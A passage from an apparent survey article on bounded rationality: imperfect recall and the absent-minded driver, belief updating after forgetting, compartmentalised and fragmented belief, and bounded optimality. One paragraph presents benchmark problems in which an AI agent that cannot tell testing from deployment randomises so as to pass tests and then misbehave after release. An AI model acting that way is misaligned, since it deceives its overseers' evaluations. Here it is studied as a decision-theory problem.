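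Forgetting need not make the driver's plan inconsistent if he matches his way of counting to his view of what he controls. The dispute is about which view of control is correct, and Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm opinion. They do say that keeping to the original plan is obviously right for a driver who can commit himself to it.

### Forgetting a fact but remembering a decision

An agent's plans can also conflict when it forgets facts but always knows where it is. Suppose a traveller's train is equally likely each day to leave from the north or the south station. He learns which one in the morning but forgets by evening. He can take a taxi at once, which is worth 2 to him on north days and 1 on south days. Or he can wait and walk to a station in the evening. Picking the right station is then worth 3 on north days and 4 on south days, and picking the wrong one is worth nothing.

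His best plan is to take the taxi on north days, wait on south days, and always walk south in the evening, which gives an average payoff of 3. But on a north morning he would rather wait and walk north, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. He can do that only if he remembers his new decision in the evening, even though he has forgotten the reason for it. If he remembers only the original plan, he will infer that it is a south day and walk the wrong way.

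Piccione and Rubinstein think a complete model must specify whether an agent can carry forward a decision without the information behind it. Their analogy is an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them when to fire. Harman's observation that people remember conclusions better than reasons suggests that this is often possible. But remembering a decision also uses memory. In the station example it takes one bit, as much as remembering the station would.

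Reviewing one choice at a time can also leave an agent stuck with a bad plan. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 for one of each. Choosing left both times is a poor plan, but changing only one of the choices would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. An agent with perfect recall would avoid this problem, because after choosing right it would remember and choose right again.

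### Why forgetting breaks the rules for changing beliefs

The driver's beliefs also change strangely. In the bar, his credence that he will avoid the disastrous area is 2/3, because six of the nine trips do. At an exit it is 4/5, because twelve of the fifteen visits belong to those six trips. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude that absentmindedness can change probabilities even without new information.

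This conflicts with the reflection principle, which requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. For example, someone who is sure she will be 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow morning should be 80 per cent confident now. The driver knows in the bar that his credence will be 4/5 at every exit he reaches, but he would be wrong to adopt that figure before he leaves.

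Ordinary forgetting also conflicts with the reflection principle. Suppose Nina sees a fair coin land heads at noon, and knows that a sedative will erase her memory of the result by evening. Her credence in heads is 1 at noon and will be 1/2 in the evening. The principle would absurdly require her to be only 50 per cent confident at noon, while she is looking at the coin. It makes sense to defer to a later self who will know everything one knows now and perhaps more, but Nina will have forgotten how the coin landed.

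Her evening credence also violates conditionalisation, which can never lower a credence of 1. Even someone with a perfect memory can violate it. Suppose Nina would have got the sedative only if the coin had landed tails, and it would have given her a false memory of heads. The coin landed heads, so she got no sedative and remembers accurately. But by evening she would seem to remember heads whichever way the coin had landed, so her credence in heads should drop to 1/2. Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La case of 2003 is a well-known challenge to both conditionalisation and the reflection principle.

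### Can a bookmaker exploit a forgetful agent?

A Dutch book over time, like Talbott's example of an agent who breaks conditionalisation, is supposed to expose irrational changes of belief. A bookmaker can take money from Nina. If the coin lands heads, he waits until evening and pays her 0.50 for her promise to pay him 1 if it landed heads. If it lands tails, he buys the equivalent promise for tails, so she loses 0.50 either way.

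But this doesn't show that Nina is irrational. The bookmaker profits because he remembers the result of the toss and she doesn't, and he could profit in the same way from anyone who had never seen the coin. If he had to make her the same offer every evening, he could no longer guarantee a profit, because she would gain with one result what she lost with the other. In Talbott's example, by contrast, the bookmaker needs no knowledge that the agent lacks.

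The driver's case is harder to dismiss, because a bookmaker as forgetful as the driver could exploit him. Milano and Perea consider two bets, one offered in the bar and the other at every exit he reaches. Suppose he keeps a credence of 2/3 throughout that he will avoid the disastrous area, and the bookmaker offers him these terms:

| | He avoids the area | He ends up there |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | wins 1.50 | loses 2.70 |
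| Bet at each exit | loses 1.00 | wins 2.20 |

At a credence of 2/3, each bet has a positive expected payoff, so he accepts both and loses 0.50 whatever happens. If he avoids the area, he passes two exits and takes the second bet twice, so his total is 1.50 − 2.00 = −0.50. If he ends up there, his total is −2.70 + 2.20 = −0.50.

Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from every pair of bets like this only if his odds on avoiding the area double when he sees an exit. His odds in the bar are 2 to 1, so they must rise to 4 to 1, which is a credence of 4/5.

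But their proof assumes that he judges the bet at an exit as though he were taking it only once. Suppose he keeps his credence of 2/3 but realises that if he accepts now, he will accept at every exit. He then expects to lose 2.00 with probability 2/3 and win 2.20 with probability 1/3, an average loss of 0.60, so he refuses. The sure loss shows that his credence is inconsistent with his view of his own choices, as in the table of plans, and he can fix this by changing either one.

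Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar trap for an agent that counts by trips. The agent is equally likely to be sent down a road with one stop or a road with two, and all the stops look alike. At each stop, someone offers it a bet that pays 1.10 if it is on the short road and loses 1 if it is on the long one. The agent thinks the two roads are equally likely, so it accepts every time, gaining 1.10 on the short road or losing 2 on the long one. It would refuse if it took into account that it would accept twice on the long road.

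### Updating after a certainty is lost

Forgetful agents still need some rule for changing their beliefs, since it would be unreasonable for Nina to become 90 per cent confident of tails in the evening. One option is to keep their starting credences and, at each moment, conditionalise them on the evidence they still have. Nina started with a credence of 1/2 in heads. At noon she has seen that the coin landed heads, so her credence is 1. In the evening she no longer has that evidence, so her credence returns to 1/2.

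Another option is to require her later credences, conditional on the fact she has forgotten, to match her earlier ones. Suppose that at noon, knowing the coin landed heads, she is 30 per cent confident that a friend who bet on it will spend the winnings on dinner. By evening she has forgotten how the coin landed. If she has learned nothing else, she should still be 30 per cent confident of the dinner on the supposition that it landed heads. This is conditionalisation run backwards, from more evidence to less. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum has developed rules for agents that lose certainties in this way.

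Both options require memory. To go back to its starting credences, an agent has to store them, which can take enormous amounts of memory, and keep a record of which evidence it still has. The backwards rule by itself doesn't determine how confident Nina should be of heads, since she was certain of it at noon. She also has to compare the evening with a time before the toss, when her evidence about the coin was the same. An agent that has also forgotten its earlier credences can't do this. A defender of time-slice epistemology would say that the agent doesn't have to, because its present evidence alone determines what it should now believe.

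### How hard is it to find a good plan?

The driver's best plan took one line of calculus. Larger problems of this kind are much harder, but they have practical uses. Programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker planned with simplified versions of the game in which players forget unimportant details (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Imperfect-Recall Games*). A team whose members can't communicate also resembles one forgetful agent, because what one member knows is unavailable when another acts.

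The expected payoff of any plan is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to actions, such as 4p − 3p<sup>2</sup> for the driver. In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues also show that any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial, which is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard when the agent cannot tell any of its decision points apart and acts at most three times, and also in some short problems without absentmindedness. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree, the diagram of every possible course of events.

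Forgetting does less harm when it is limited to the agent's own past choices, because an agent that follows a plan without randomising can work out from the plan what it must have done. Problems with roughly this kind of forgetting are known as A-loss recall problems, and an algorithm can solve them quickly. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this class.

An agent can also settle for a plan that no change at a single moment would improve, which is the test Aumann, Hart and Perry apply at an exit. Equivalently, no small change in the plan's probabilities gives a first-order gain. The best plan is always one such plan. Tewolde and colleagues report that a computer can find one to moderate precision in a reasonable time, although very high precision is probably infeasible in the worst case.

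With two players, there may be no stable outcome. In one example, a footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive there. If she picks at random each time, her choices often fail to match, and she would do better to settle on one side. So at least one player always has a reason to change strategy.

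Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how well practical methods work on 61 problems. Some involve an AI agent that can't tell whether it is being tested in a simulation or has been released. Like the driver, this agent may face the same choice several times without knowing which time counts. Suppose it is released only if it behaves well in two tests, and after release it gets 10 for misbehaving or 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is g<sup>2</sup>(10 − 9g), so it does best to behave well about 74 per cent of the time. Other problems resemble the game Battleship, played by someone who forgets every missed shot.

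A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28 per cent of the problems. It failed on every simulation problem whose decision tree had more than about 100,000 nodes, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Methods that improve a plan step by step handled much larger problems. Regret matching methods, which shift probability towards actions that would have done better so far, were the most successful. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, one version took seven minutes, while ordinary gradient descent took 45.

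On the problems that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the step-by-step methods found plans as good as the exact program's wherever the exact program finished, but those were the small problems. On one random problem with 42,000 nodes, the exact program ran out of time with a plan worth 0.69, and none of the step-by-step methods typically got above 0.65. They also constructed a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

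## Should a limited reasoner keep its beliefs in separate compartments?

The absent-minded driver no longer had the information he needed, but people also fail to use information they still remember. Suppose a man who doesn't want to die checks whether a petrol tank is empty by looking inside while holding a lit match close by. He believes that flames ignite petrol, since he uses matches to light bonfires, and that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch its tip.

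Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, calls this man Smith and explains his mistake by the way he files his beliefs. Smith needed light, so he recalled what he knew about sources of light, but not what he knew about starting fires, which was in another file. Dividing beliefs into groups that rarely come to mind together is called compartmentalisation, and Cherniak argues that no reasoner with a memory like ours could do without it.

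### Cherniak's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A reasoner can compare beliefs, draw conclusions from them or act on them only while they are in its small working memory.
2. To act sensibly, it must therefore recall beliefs that bear on what it is doing, at least some of the time.
3. Long-term memory holds too much for the reasoner to search all of it before the time to act has passed.
4. The reasoner must therefore search only part of its memory, and a random part will rarely contain what it needs.
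5. A partial search does better than chance if the reasoner files related beliefs together and looks in the relevant file.
6. Beliefs in different files then rarely reach working memory together, so the reasoner usually misses conflicts between them and conclusions that need both.

Cherniak concludes that even a person with a well-organised memory will sometimes act irrationally, and that recall can't be fast enough to be useful without these mistakes. He claims that people need some system for filing their beliefs, but not that the one they use is the best possible.

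Smaller files are faster to search, but fewer pairs of beliefs share a file. If a reasoner has a million beliefs and can check 1,000 a second, searching them all takes about 17 minutes. With 1,000 files of 1,000 beliefs each, it can search one file in a second, but only about 0.1 per cent of all pairs share a file. With ten files of 100,000, about 10 per cent of pairs share a file, but searching one takes 100 seconds. Filing by subject helps because beliefs about the same subject are more likely to conflict than beliefs picked at random.

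Step 3 is true of people but not of every reasoner. Cherniak grants that a system with few beliefs or a very fast search could look through all of them, and a computer might search a million stored sentences in a second. A fast search solves the problem of recall but not the problem of consistency, because finding a conflict is much harder than finding a belief. To check whether a new belief conflicts with some pair of the million old ones, the computer would have to consider about 500 billion pairs.

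Cherniak also gives a historical example. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that bacteria do not grow in these spots. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they filed the spots under laboratory contamination, away from their theories about bacterial growth. This is weaker evidence than Smith's case, because the microbiologists' beliefs implied only that something about moulds stops bacteria from growing. It took a further guess to conclude that moulds release a substance.

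It is simpler to suppose that Smith believed all along that the match could ignite petrol, and failed to recall it at the fatal moment, than to suppose that he did not believe it then. Cherniak argues that on the second view Smith would keep changing his mind without learning anything new. He would believe it when he lit a bonfire, stop believing it at the tank and believe it again at the next bonfire.

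### Two standards of rationality

Suppose Jones proves early in a long derivation that a = b, and much later that b = c, but then can't work out whether a = c. This is an ordinary lapse if he doesn't have both results in mind. But if we reminded him of both and he still couldn't see that a = c, we would suspect that he hadn't understood us.

Cherniak applies a stricter standard to beliefs in working memory than to beliefs in long-term memory. Neither standard requires perfect consistency or closure. His general requirement, which he calls minimal rationality, is that an agent draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them. In his view, something that did neither would not count as having beliefs.

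He argues that any reasoner with a small working memory and a largely inactive store needs the stricter standard. Stored beliefs do not interact, so contradictions accumulate among them. The reasoner can repair them only when they come into working memory. If it were no better at noticing contradictions there, the whole store would eventually become too inconsistent to count as a set of beliefs. (The psychologist William McGuire studied a related effect, in which people's beliefs become more consistent after they simply state them.)

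### Four ways to file beliefs badly

A memory can have more or fewer compartments, and it can be easier or harder to recall beliefs from two of them together. Cherniak describes four ways a filing system can fail, and an imaginary doctor can illustrate them.

| Failure | What happens to the doctor |
|---|---|
| No compartments | While choosing a drug, she is as likely to think of a football score as of the patient's allergy. |
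| Many small, sealed compartments | She knows about the allergy and knows what is in the drug, but the two facts never come to mind together. |
| A few large, sealed compartments | She has one full set of beliefs at the hospital and a conflicting set at home, as if she were two people. |
| Badly chosen compartments | She files patients by hair colour, so facts that she needs together are in different files. |

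How a reasoner should file its beliefs depends partly on its goals. If two beliefs together imply a third, filing them together helps only if the third is useful. Cherniak makes an exception for inconsistent beliefs, which are always relevant to each other because every reasoner needs some consistency.

That exception is hard to act on, because a reasoner would have to know which beliefs conflict before it could file them together, and then it could simply remove the conflict. It has to file by subject instead and hope that most conflicts arise within a subject. This works badly when different subjects turn out to be connected, as when a detective's beliefs about a timetable bear on her beliefs about a suspect.

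### Keeping trivial beliefs out

A reasoner can also make its memory easier to search by storing less. In *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman proposed a rule against cluttering the mind with trivialities. For example, the belief that the train is running entails that either the train is running or the moon is made of cheese, but inferring such consequences would only waste time and fill memory. Harman concluded that a person has no general duty to believe what follows from her beliefs.

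Cherniak makes a similar point about gathering evidence. Someone could spend a lifetime collecting facts with no foreseeable use, so a limited reasoner has to choose what to investigate. Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful, since nobody can judge its usefulness before finishing it. Cherniak replies that a reasoner only needs to choose better than chance, and that people can often tell whether a subject bears on what they are doing.

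A rule against clutter will sometimes exclude a fact that later matters. The clear spots around moulds must have seemed trivial to many who saw them. The rule also gives a practical reason not to form a belief, even when the evidence fully supports it. It therefore fits better with Cherniak's view that rationality includes managing memory well than with the view that only evidence matters to what a person should believe.

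### The preface paradox

Anna has written a history book and believes everything in it after years of study. But she knows she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book surely contains at least one error. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true, a problem known as the preface paradox.

Suppose the book makes 300 claims, Anna is 99 per cent confident of each, and errors in different claims are independent. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent confident that there is an error. These credences are coherent. Her beliefs are inconsistent only if we treat her as believing outright both each claim and the preface. As with the chain of implications from A to Z, checking smaller groups of her beliefs would never reveal the inconsistency.

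Cherniak thinks that whether a person can rationally say some of her beliefs are false depends on how many beliefs she is talking about. It would be irrational to say "p, and something in the set containing only p is false", and almost as bad to say this about a set of two beliefs. But a person's total set of beliefs is too large to check and is spread over many files, so it is probably inconsistent already. Adding the belief that some of her beliefs are false therefore does little harm, and that belief is very likely to be true. Cherniak rejects the advice of the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who held that people should not accept such a statement because it guarantees inconsistency.

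Cherniak is right that Anna should accept that she has made mistakes, but his explanation doesn't fully cover her book. Even if its 300 claims were consistent and all stored in one compartment, she would still have good reason to expect an error, because she is fallible. His argument does explain why the inconsistency in her beliefs does so little damage. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but a reasoner that draws only a few useful conclusions won't infer unrelated claims from it.

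In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) also uses the idea of a divided mind, but to defend consistency. He argues that none of the rational beliefs in the case are inconsistent. This would follow if beliefs had to be consistent only within each compartment, and Anna kept her opinion of her reliability in a different compartment from her opinions about history. But she seems able to think about both at once, since she has to consider the book's contents to write its preface.

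### Fragmented belief

Philosophers of language and mind reached a similar theory starting from a different problem, and they usually call the compartments "fragments". In the possible worlds model that Hintikka introduced, a person believes whatever is true in every world she hasn't ruled out. This model cannot represent ordinary inconsistent beliefs. If her beliefs conflict, no worlds remain, so every claim is trivially true in all the remaining worlds and she counts as believing everything.

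Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, adapts David Lewis's well-known 1982 case. A man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two are parallel. Some of the directions he gives would be right if the first two beliefs were true, and others if the third were. He has never considered all three beliefs together.

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker kept the possible worlds model but allowed a person to have several sets of worlds, one for each fragment. In Magellan's case, one set contains only worlds where Apple Street runs north to south and Banana Street runs east to west, and the other contains only worlds where the two streets are parallel. Each fragment is consistent and closed under logical consequence, but his beliefs as a whole are neither. He believes each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because no fragment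 contains all three.

This theory requires much more of each fragment than Cherniak requires of working memory. Suppose someone believes that a box contains exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each and nothing else. In every world where that is true, the box contains 156 eggs, so a fragment that includes the belief about the cartons also includes the belief about the total. Yet the person might not have worked out the total. Stalnaker answers that mathematical ignorance is really ignorance about language, such as not knowing that two expressions name the same number. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that even if Stalnaker's appeals to fragments and to ignorance about language are both plausible, combining them still fails to explain why people are not logically omniscient.

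Chess raises the same difficulty. The rules and the position together can determine the better move, as noted in an exchange on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog (2004). If people missed consequences only because the premises were in different fragments, a player who missed that move must have failed to combine the rules with the position. But a weak player can have the board in front of her and the rules in mind. She misses the move because she is short of computing time, and dividing her beliefs differently wouldn't help.

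Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the theory by asking what information a person can use for each purpose. In an example of Norby's, someone can't remember that the capital of Oregon is Salem until she sees the letters "Sal". The information is available to her for one task but not the other, which we miss if we ask only whether she knows the answer. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, considers such differences the main reason to prefer fragmented models to unified ones.

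In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022), Elga and Rayo apply expected utility theory to the choice of what to think about next. On their account, rationality requires logical competence and often requires following trains of thought that make one's state of mind more unified, but it doesn't require omniscience. Smith would not have to search all his beliefs before looking into the tank, but someone about to do something dangerous has good reason to spend a few seconds thinking about what could go wrong.

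### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes mistakes like Magellan's. He first asks what a fragment is supposed to be. Psychologists divide memory into systems, and there is evidence that one handles knowledge of animals and another knowledge of tools. But these systems are not fragments, because two beliefs in the same system can come to mind on different occasions.

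Suppose someone believes that octopuses have eight legs and aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might remind her of the beliefs about octopuses but not of the belief that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. Although all these beliefs concern animals, she could miss the conflict, just as Magellan does. Groups of associated memories don't match fragments either, since two memories may share some cues but not others.

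Norby's other main objection is that the theory makes no real predictions. It implies that if someone believes a claim, she will act on it when the fragment containing it is active. But he argues that philosophers have no account of what makes a fragment active except that the person is acting on the beliefs in it. The prediction is then only that she will act on the belief when she acts on it. If psychologists discovered which cues bring which beliefs to mind, we could make real predictions without mentioning fragments.

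A defender could retreat to the weaker claim that a person acts on each of her beliefs in some circumstances. Norby replies that she also acts in some circumstances on things she doesn't believe. Suppose a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation going, you accept for a while that it is and talk as if it were.

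The last objection has a fairly good answer. If someone asked you directly whether the tooth was gold, you would say no, whereas Magellan would sincerely assert any of his three beliefs if asked about it alone. The charge that the theory is trivial is more serious, but we can also answer it if we can observe recall separately from action, for example by asking people what comes to mind before they choose what to do. Fragments would then be useful if beliefs came to mind in groups. Suppose that whenever Smith was looking for light, he forgot both that matches start fires and other facts about fire. We could then use one lapse to predict another.

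If each belief had its own cues, however, fragments would only be a convenient summary of many separate facts about recall. Norby's examples suggest that the groups are at least untidy. This is compatible with Cherniak's argument, because he counts two beliefs as in different compartments if they merely tend not to come to mind together. The possible worlds version needs sharper boundaries, since every belief has to belong to definite fragments.

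Supporters also say the theory is useful for more than explaining mistakes. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher applies it to a puzzle about conditionalisation. If a scientist is already certain of some evidence, learning it again cannot change her credences, so it is hard to see how that evidence could support a theory she has only just thought of. Fleisher argues that fragmentation offers the best solution.

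### Questions instead of compartments

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek keeps Cherniak's idea of minimal rationality but does without compartments. He objects that compartments place too few limits on what a person can believe. Someone could believe a claim in one compartment and its negation in another, so we could infer nothing about what she doesn't believe from what she does. Requiring every pair of compartments to be consistent would solve this, but it seems arbitrary to require consistency of pairs and not of groups of three or four.

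On Hoek's theory, every belief is an answer to a question, and a question divides the possible worlds into groups. "What date is it?" groups worlds by date, and "What month is it?" groups them by month. The month question is part of the date question, because any complete answer about the date settles the month. The theory's main rule is that a person's view on a question must match her views on all its parts. If she believes it is 13 March, she must believe it is March, and if she can't decide between 13 March and 13 April, she can't be sure of the month.

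The rule doesn't require anyone to consider a particular question. In an example Hoek takes from Stalnaker, King William believed that England could avoid war with France. He had no belief about avoiding nuclear war with France, because nobody in his time could have asked about it.

This lets Hoek distinguish blatant inconsistencies, which a rational person must avoid, from opaque ones, which she may overlook. An inconsistency is blatant if two beliefs give conflicting answers to a question that is part of both. For example, if a person has one view about the ages of Alice and Bob and another about the ages of Bob and Carmen, the two views must agree on Bob's age.

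Other inconsistencies are opaque. Suppose Joe believes that he is free on Wednesday, that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, and that the party is on Wednesday. These beliefs answer three questions that have no part in common, so he can hold all three without breaking the rule. If he combines the second and third, he comes to believe that he has to go to a party on Wednesday. If he combines the first and third, he comes to believe that he is free on the day of the party. The conflict is now blatant, because both new beliefs answer the question of whether he has to go to the party on Wednesday.

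Beliefs can be opaquely inconsistent even when their questions overlap. Hoek's example is someone who believes that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs concern the height of the same person without disagreeing about it, but the three can't all be true.

Hoek's theory explains mistakes such as Joe's and Smith's well, because it attributes them to a question that was never asked. It does less well with Magellan. To give directions that use both streets, he seems to need a view about which way each one runs. Whether the streets are parallel is part of that question, so his view implies that they are not. If he still believes they are parallel, his inconsistency is blatant, and under Hoek's theory he is less than minimally rational. Hoek accepts that people with split brains or dissociative disorders may have fragmented beliefs,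 but Magellan seems to be making a more ordinary mistake.

The theory also has to attribute much of the effort of reasoning to considering large questions. Someone can know how many cartons are in a box without having combined this with how many eggs each carton holds. Once she takes up the combined question, she must already have a view about the total number of eggs, because that question is part of the combined one. Hoek lists large questions among the things that make inferences hard. Like a truth table, a combined question doubles in size with each independent yes-or-no question added.

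### Logics with two memory stores

Logicians have also built models in which an agent has to bring information into working memory before using it. Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, use B for a belief in working memory and K for background knowledge in long-term memory. In their logic, an agent can perceive something, forget something, join two beliefs with "and", or draw an inference. The inference rule is:

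If B(p) and K(p → q), then B(q) holds after the agent infers q from p.

In the standard model of belief, an agent that satisfied both conditions would already believe q. Here it believes q only after it takes the step. In the example, two robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person. A red light means she needs help, and a green light means she is resting and doesn't want to be disturbed. Both robots know what red means, but only Anne knows what green means.

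When the red light comes on, both robots believe that it is red, but they don't believe that the person needs help until they take the inference step. If the green light comes on instead, the same kind of step leads Anne to believe that the person is resting. Bob concludes nothing, because he doesn't know the rule he would need to retrieve.

The logic still makes some inferences automatic. If an agent knows that two claims always go together, it can't believe one without believing the other. In the robots' case, the person might need help without having switched on the light, so "the light is red" and "she needs help" are different beliefs. If the robots also knew that she always switched on the light when she needed help, they would believe that she needed help as soon as they saw the red light, without further reasoning.

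The long-term store is also far better than a person's. Balbiani and colleagues assume that its contents are true, stable and closed under logical consequence, so it can't contain conflicting files. Their logic sets no limit on how many beliefs working memory can hold. It therefore models the first step of Cherniak's argument, that an agent must bring beliefs to mind before using them, but not the difficulty of finding them.

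*Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Pitoni, 2019) adds times to the beliefs and replaces arbitrary forgetting with a rule for removing conflicts. Suppose an agent believes that someone will be married from time 6 onwards, then learns that she divorced at time 8. The agent can use its background knowledge that nobody is both married and divorced to replace the old belief with two new ones, that she was married from time 6 to time 8 and has been divorced since time 9. The conflict remains until the agent carries out this step, as it would with any other inference.

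### When sensible forgetting divides a group

A reasoner can forget the reasons on one side of a conflict instead of keeping the two sides in separate compartments. *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) simulates groups of agents who do this. Each group has 50 agents debating a single claim, such as whether a defendant is guilty. There are 500 possible reasons, each with a weight for or against the claim, and most are weak. An agent adds up the weights on each side and believes whichever side has the larger total.

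At each step, a randomly chosen agent shares one of its reasons with everyone. An agent with a limited memory can keep only seven reasons, so when it gets an eighth it has to forget one. Singer and colleagues compare three ways of choosing which to forget. Simple-minded agents forget a reason at random. Weight-minded agents forget the weakest. Coherence-minded agents work out which side all eight reasons favour overall, then forget the weakest reason on the other side, if there is one.

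A smaller example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a juror can remember only three reasons. She starts with two reasons for guilt, with weights 1.2 and 0.5, and one against, with weight 0.9. She then hears two more reasons against guilt, each with weight 0.6. The table gives her total weight for guilt minus her total weight against it.

| | Unlimited memory | Weight-minded | Coherence-minded |
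|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| After one new reason | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| After both new reasons | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The coherence-minded juror takes each of the two new reasons into account before she forgets it. But neither is strong enough alone to change her mind, and she never remembers both at once. Another coherence-minded juror who starts with different reasons could hear the same discussion and settle on the opposite verdict.

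In the simulations, agents with unlimited memory all ended up with the same reasons and the same view, after an average of 61,291 steps (excluding 32 of 1,000 runs that hadn't finished after 100,000 steps). Simple-minded agents also came to agree, after an average of only 3,633 steps. They agreed faster because they forgot most of the reasons, so their agreement is not a sign that they were right. Groups of coherence-minded agents tended to split into opposing camps, even though every agent heard everything the others said.

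Singer and colleagues argue that coherence-minded forgetting is rational for agents with limited memories, so polarisation needn't be a sign of irrationality. Their simulations don't settle whether such forgetting is rational. Each agent's belief always fits the reasons it remembers, but an agent that knew how it forgot would know that those reasons were a biased sample, and could be less confident than they alone would justify. The agents in the model never make this correction.

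An agent with a small memory can't easily avoid choosing what to forget. It could store only a running total of the weights, but agents in the model often hear the same reason again, and it would count that reason each time. To prevent this, it would have to record which of the 500 reasons it had already heard, which takes 500 bits. Identifying the seven reasons it remembers takes only 63 bits. But the agent doesn't have to choose what to forget based on which side a reason supports.

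The simulations are meant to show only that limited memory could produce polarisation in this way. Real reasons don't have fixed weights, and people can challenge each other's reasoning, which the agents can't do. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst offers a rival explanation based on ambiguous evidence, where the rational response isn't obvious. He argues that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move, and that a theory of polarisation should explain how this can be rational. A coherence-minded agent that knew its own rule could make such a prediction, since it would expect to keep the reasons that support its present view and forget the others.

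## What should an agent believe and do when computation has a price?

Cherniak's filing system and the coherence-minded juror's way of forgetting save time or memory but lead to mistakes. To judge whether the saving is worthwhile, we have to measure it on the same scale as the mistakes. Some theories do this by penalizing the agent for computation. Others fix the machine and identify the best use of it.

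### From the best action to the best program

According to decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. But finding that action takes time, and it may no longer be the best one when the agent finds it. A chess program that searched every line of play would choose the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

The agent could instead choose how much to think about each decision, taking into account the time and computation that thinking uses. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II rationality". But choosing the best amount also takes thought, and is often harder than the original decision. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) avoid this difficulty by evaluating whole programs instead of single actions or single episodes of thinking.

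Their standard is bounded optimality. Let M be a machine and E the environments it might face, each with a probability. V(p, M, E) is the expected utility of running program p on M in those environments. A program p* is bounded-optimal if

V(p*, M, E) ≥ V(p, M, E) for every program p that M can run.

Some program always meets this standard on a machine with finite memory, because only finitely many programs fit in that memory and at least one of them must be the best. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> programs, and at least one of these would score best at tournament chess. Nobody knows which, so a designer may not be able to find it.

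The definition also explicitly holds the limits of M fixed. Carr thought any standard for limited reasoners would have to settle by convention which limits to hold fixed. The definition works well for a computer with a published specification, but nobody has a complete description of the machine that a person runs on.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for one worth 0.7. If the agent has exactly 8 seconds, it should use the third rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the third rule has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing before it, so its expected value is 0.21. The second rule has a 50 per cent chance and an expected value of 0.25, and no sequence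 of the three rules does better.

An agent can sometimes do better by running a quick rule first and a slower one afterwards than by running a single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters and must finish each letter before the next arrives. When a letter arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of rules scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single rule on the same hardware.

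### Almost the best program

Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster or larger by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine. The worst-case version compares the programs' worst results in environments of the same size, and the program must do at least as well at every size above some threshold.

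The plain counter for the two coins shows why this slack is useful. With 16 memory states, it is wrong far more often than the best possible machine of that size. One more bit of memory gives it 32 states and reduces its error to 0.0015, which is below Hellman and Cover's limit for 16 states.

A program can meet the weaker standard even if the deadline is unknown. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Doubling can overshoot the time needed by a factor of two, and the earlier attempts together take about as long as the last one, so a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for both.

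### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, let the agent choose any program from a set and charge it for what the program uses. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world s, the input t, the program's output O and its cost C. It picks the program with the highest expected utility:

Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O, C), added up over all states and inputs.

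Halpern and Pass deliberately don't specify what C measures. It could be running time, memory, the number of memory states or even the difficulty of thinking of the program.

In the main example, an agent is asked whether a number is prime. It gets $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. To see what computation is worth here, suppose the numbers are below 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion), half of them are prime, and each division costs the agent $0.05 in effort. The agent divides by small primes in turn, answers "not prime" as soon as one divides the number exactly, and answers "prime" if none does.

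| Program | Expected payoff ($) | Average cost ($) | Net ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
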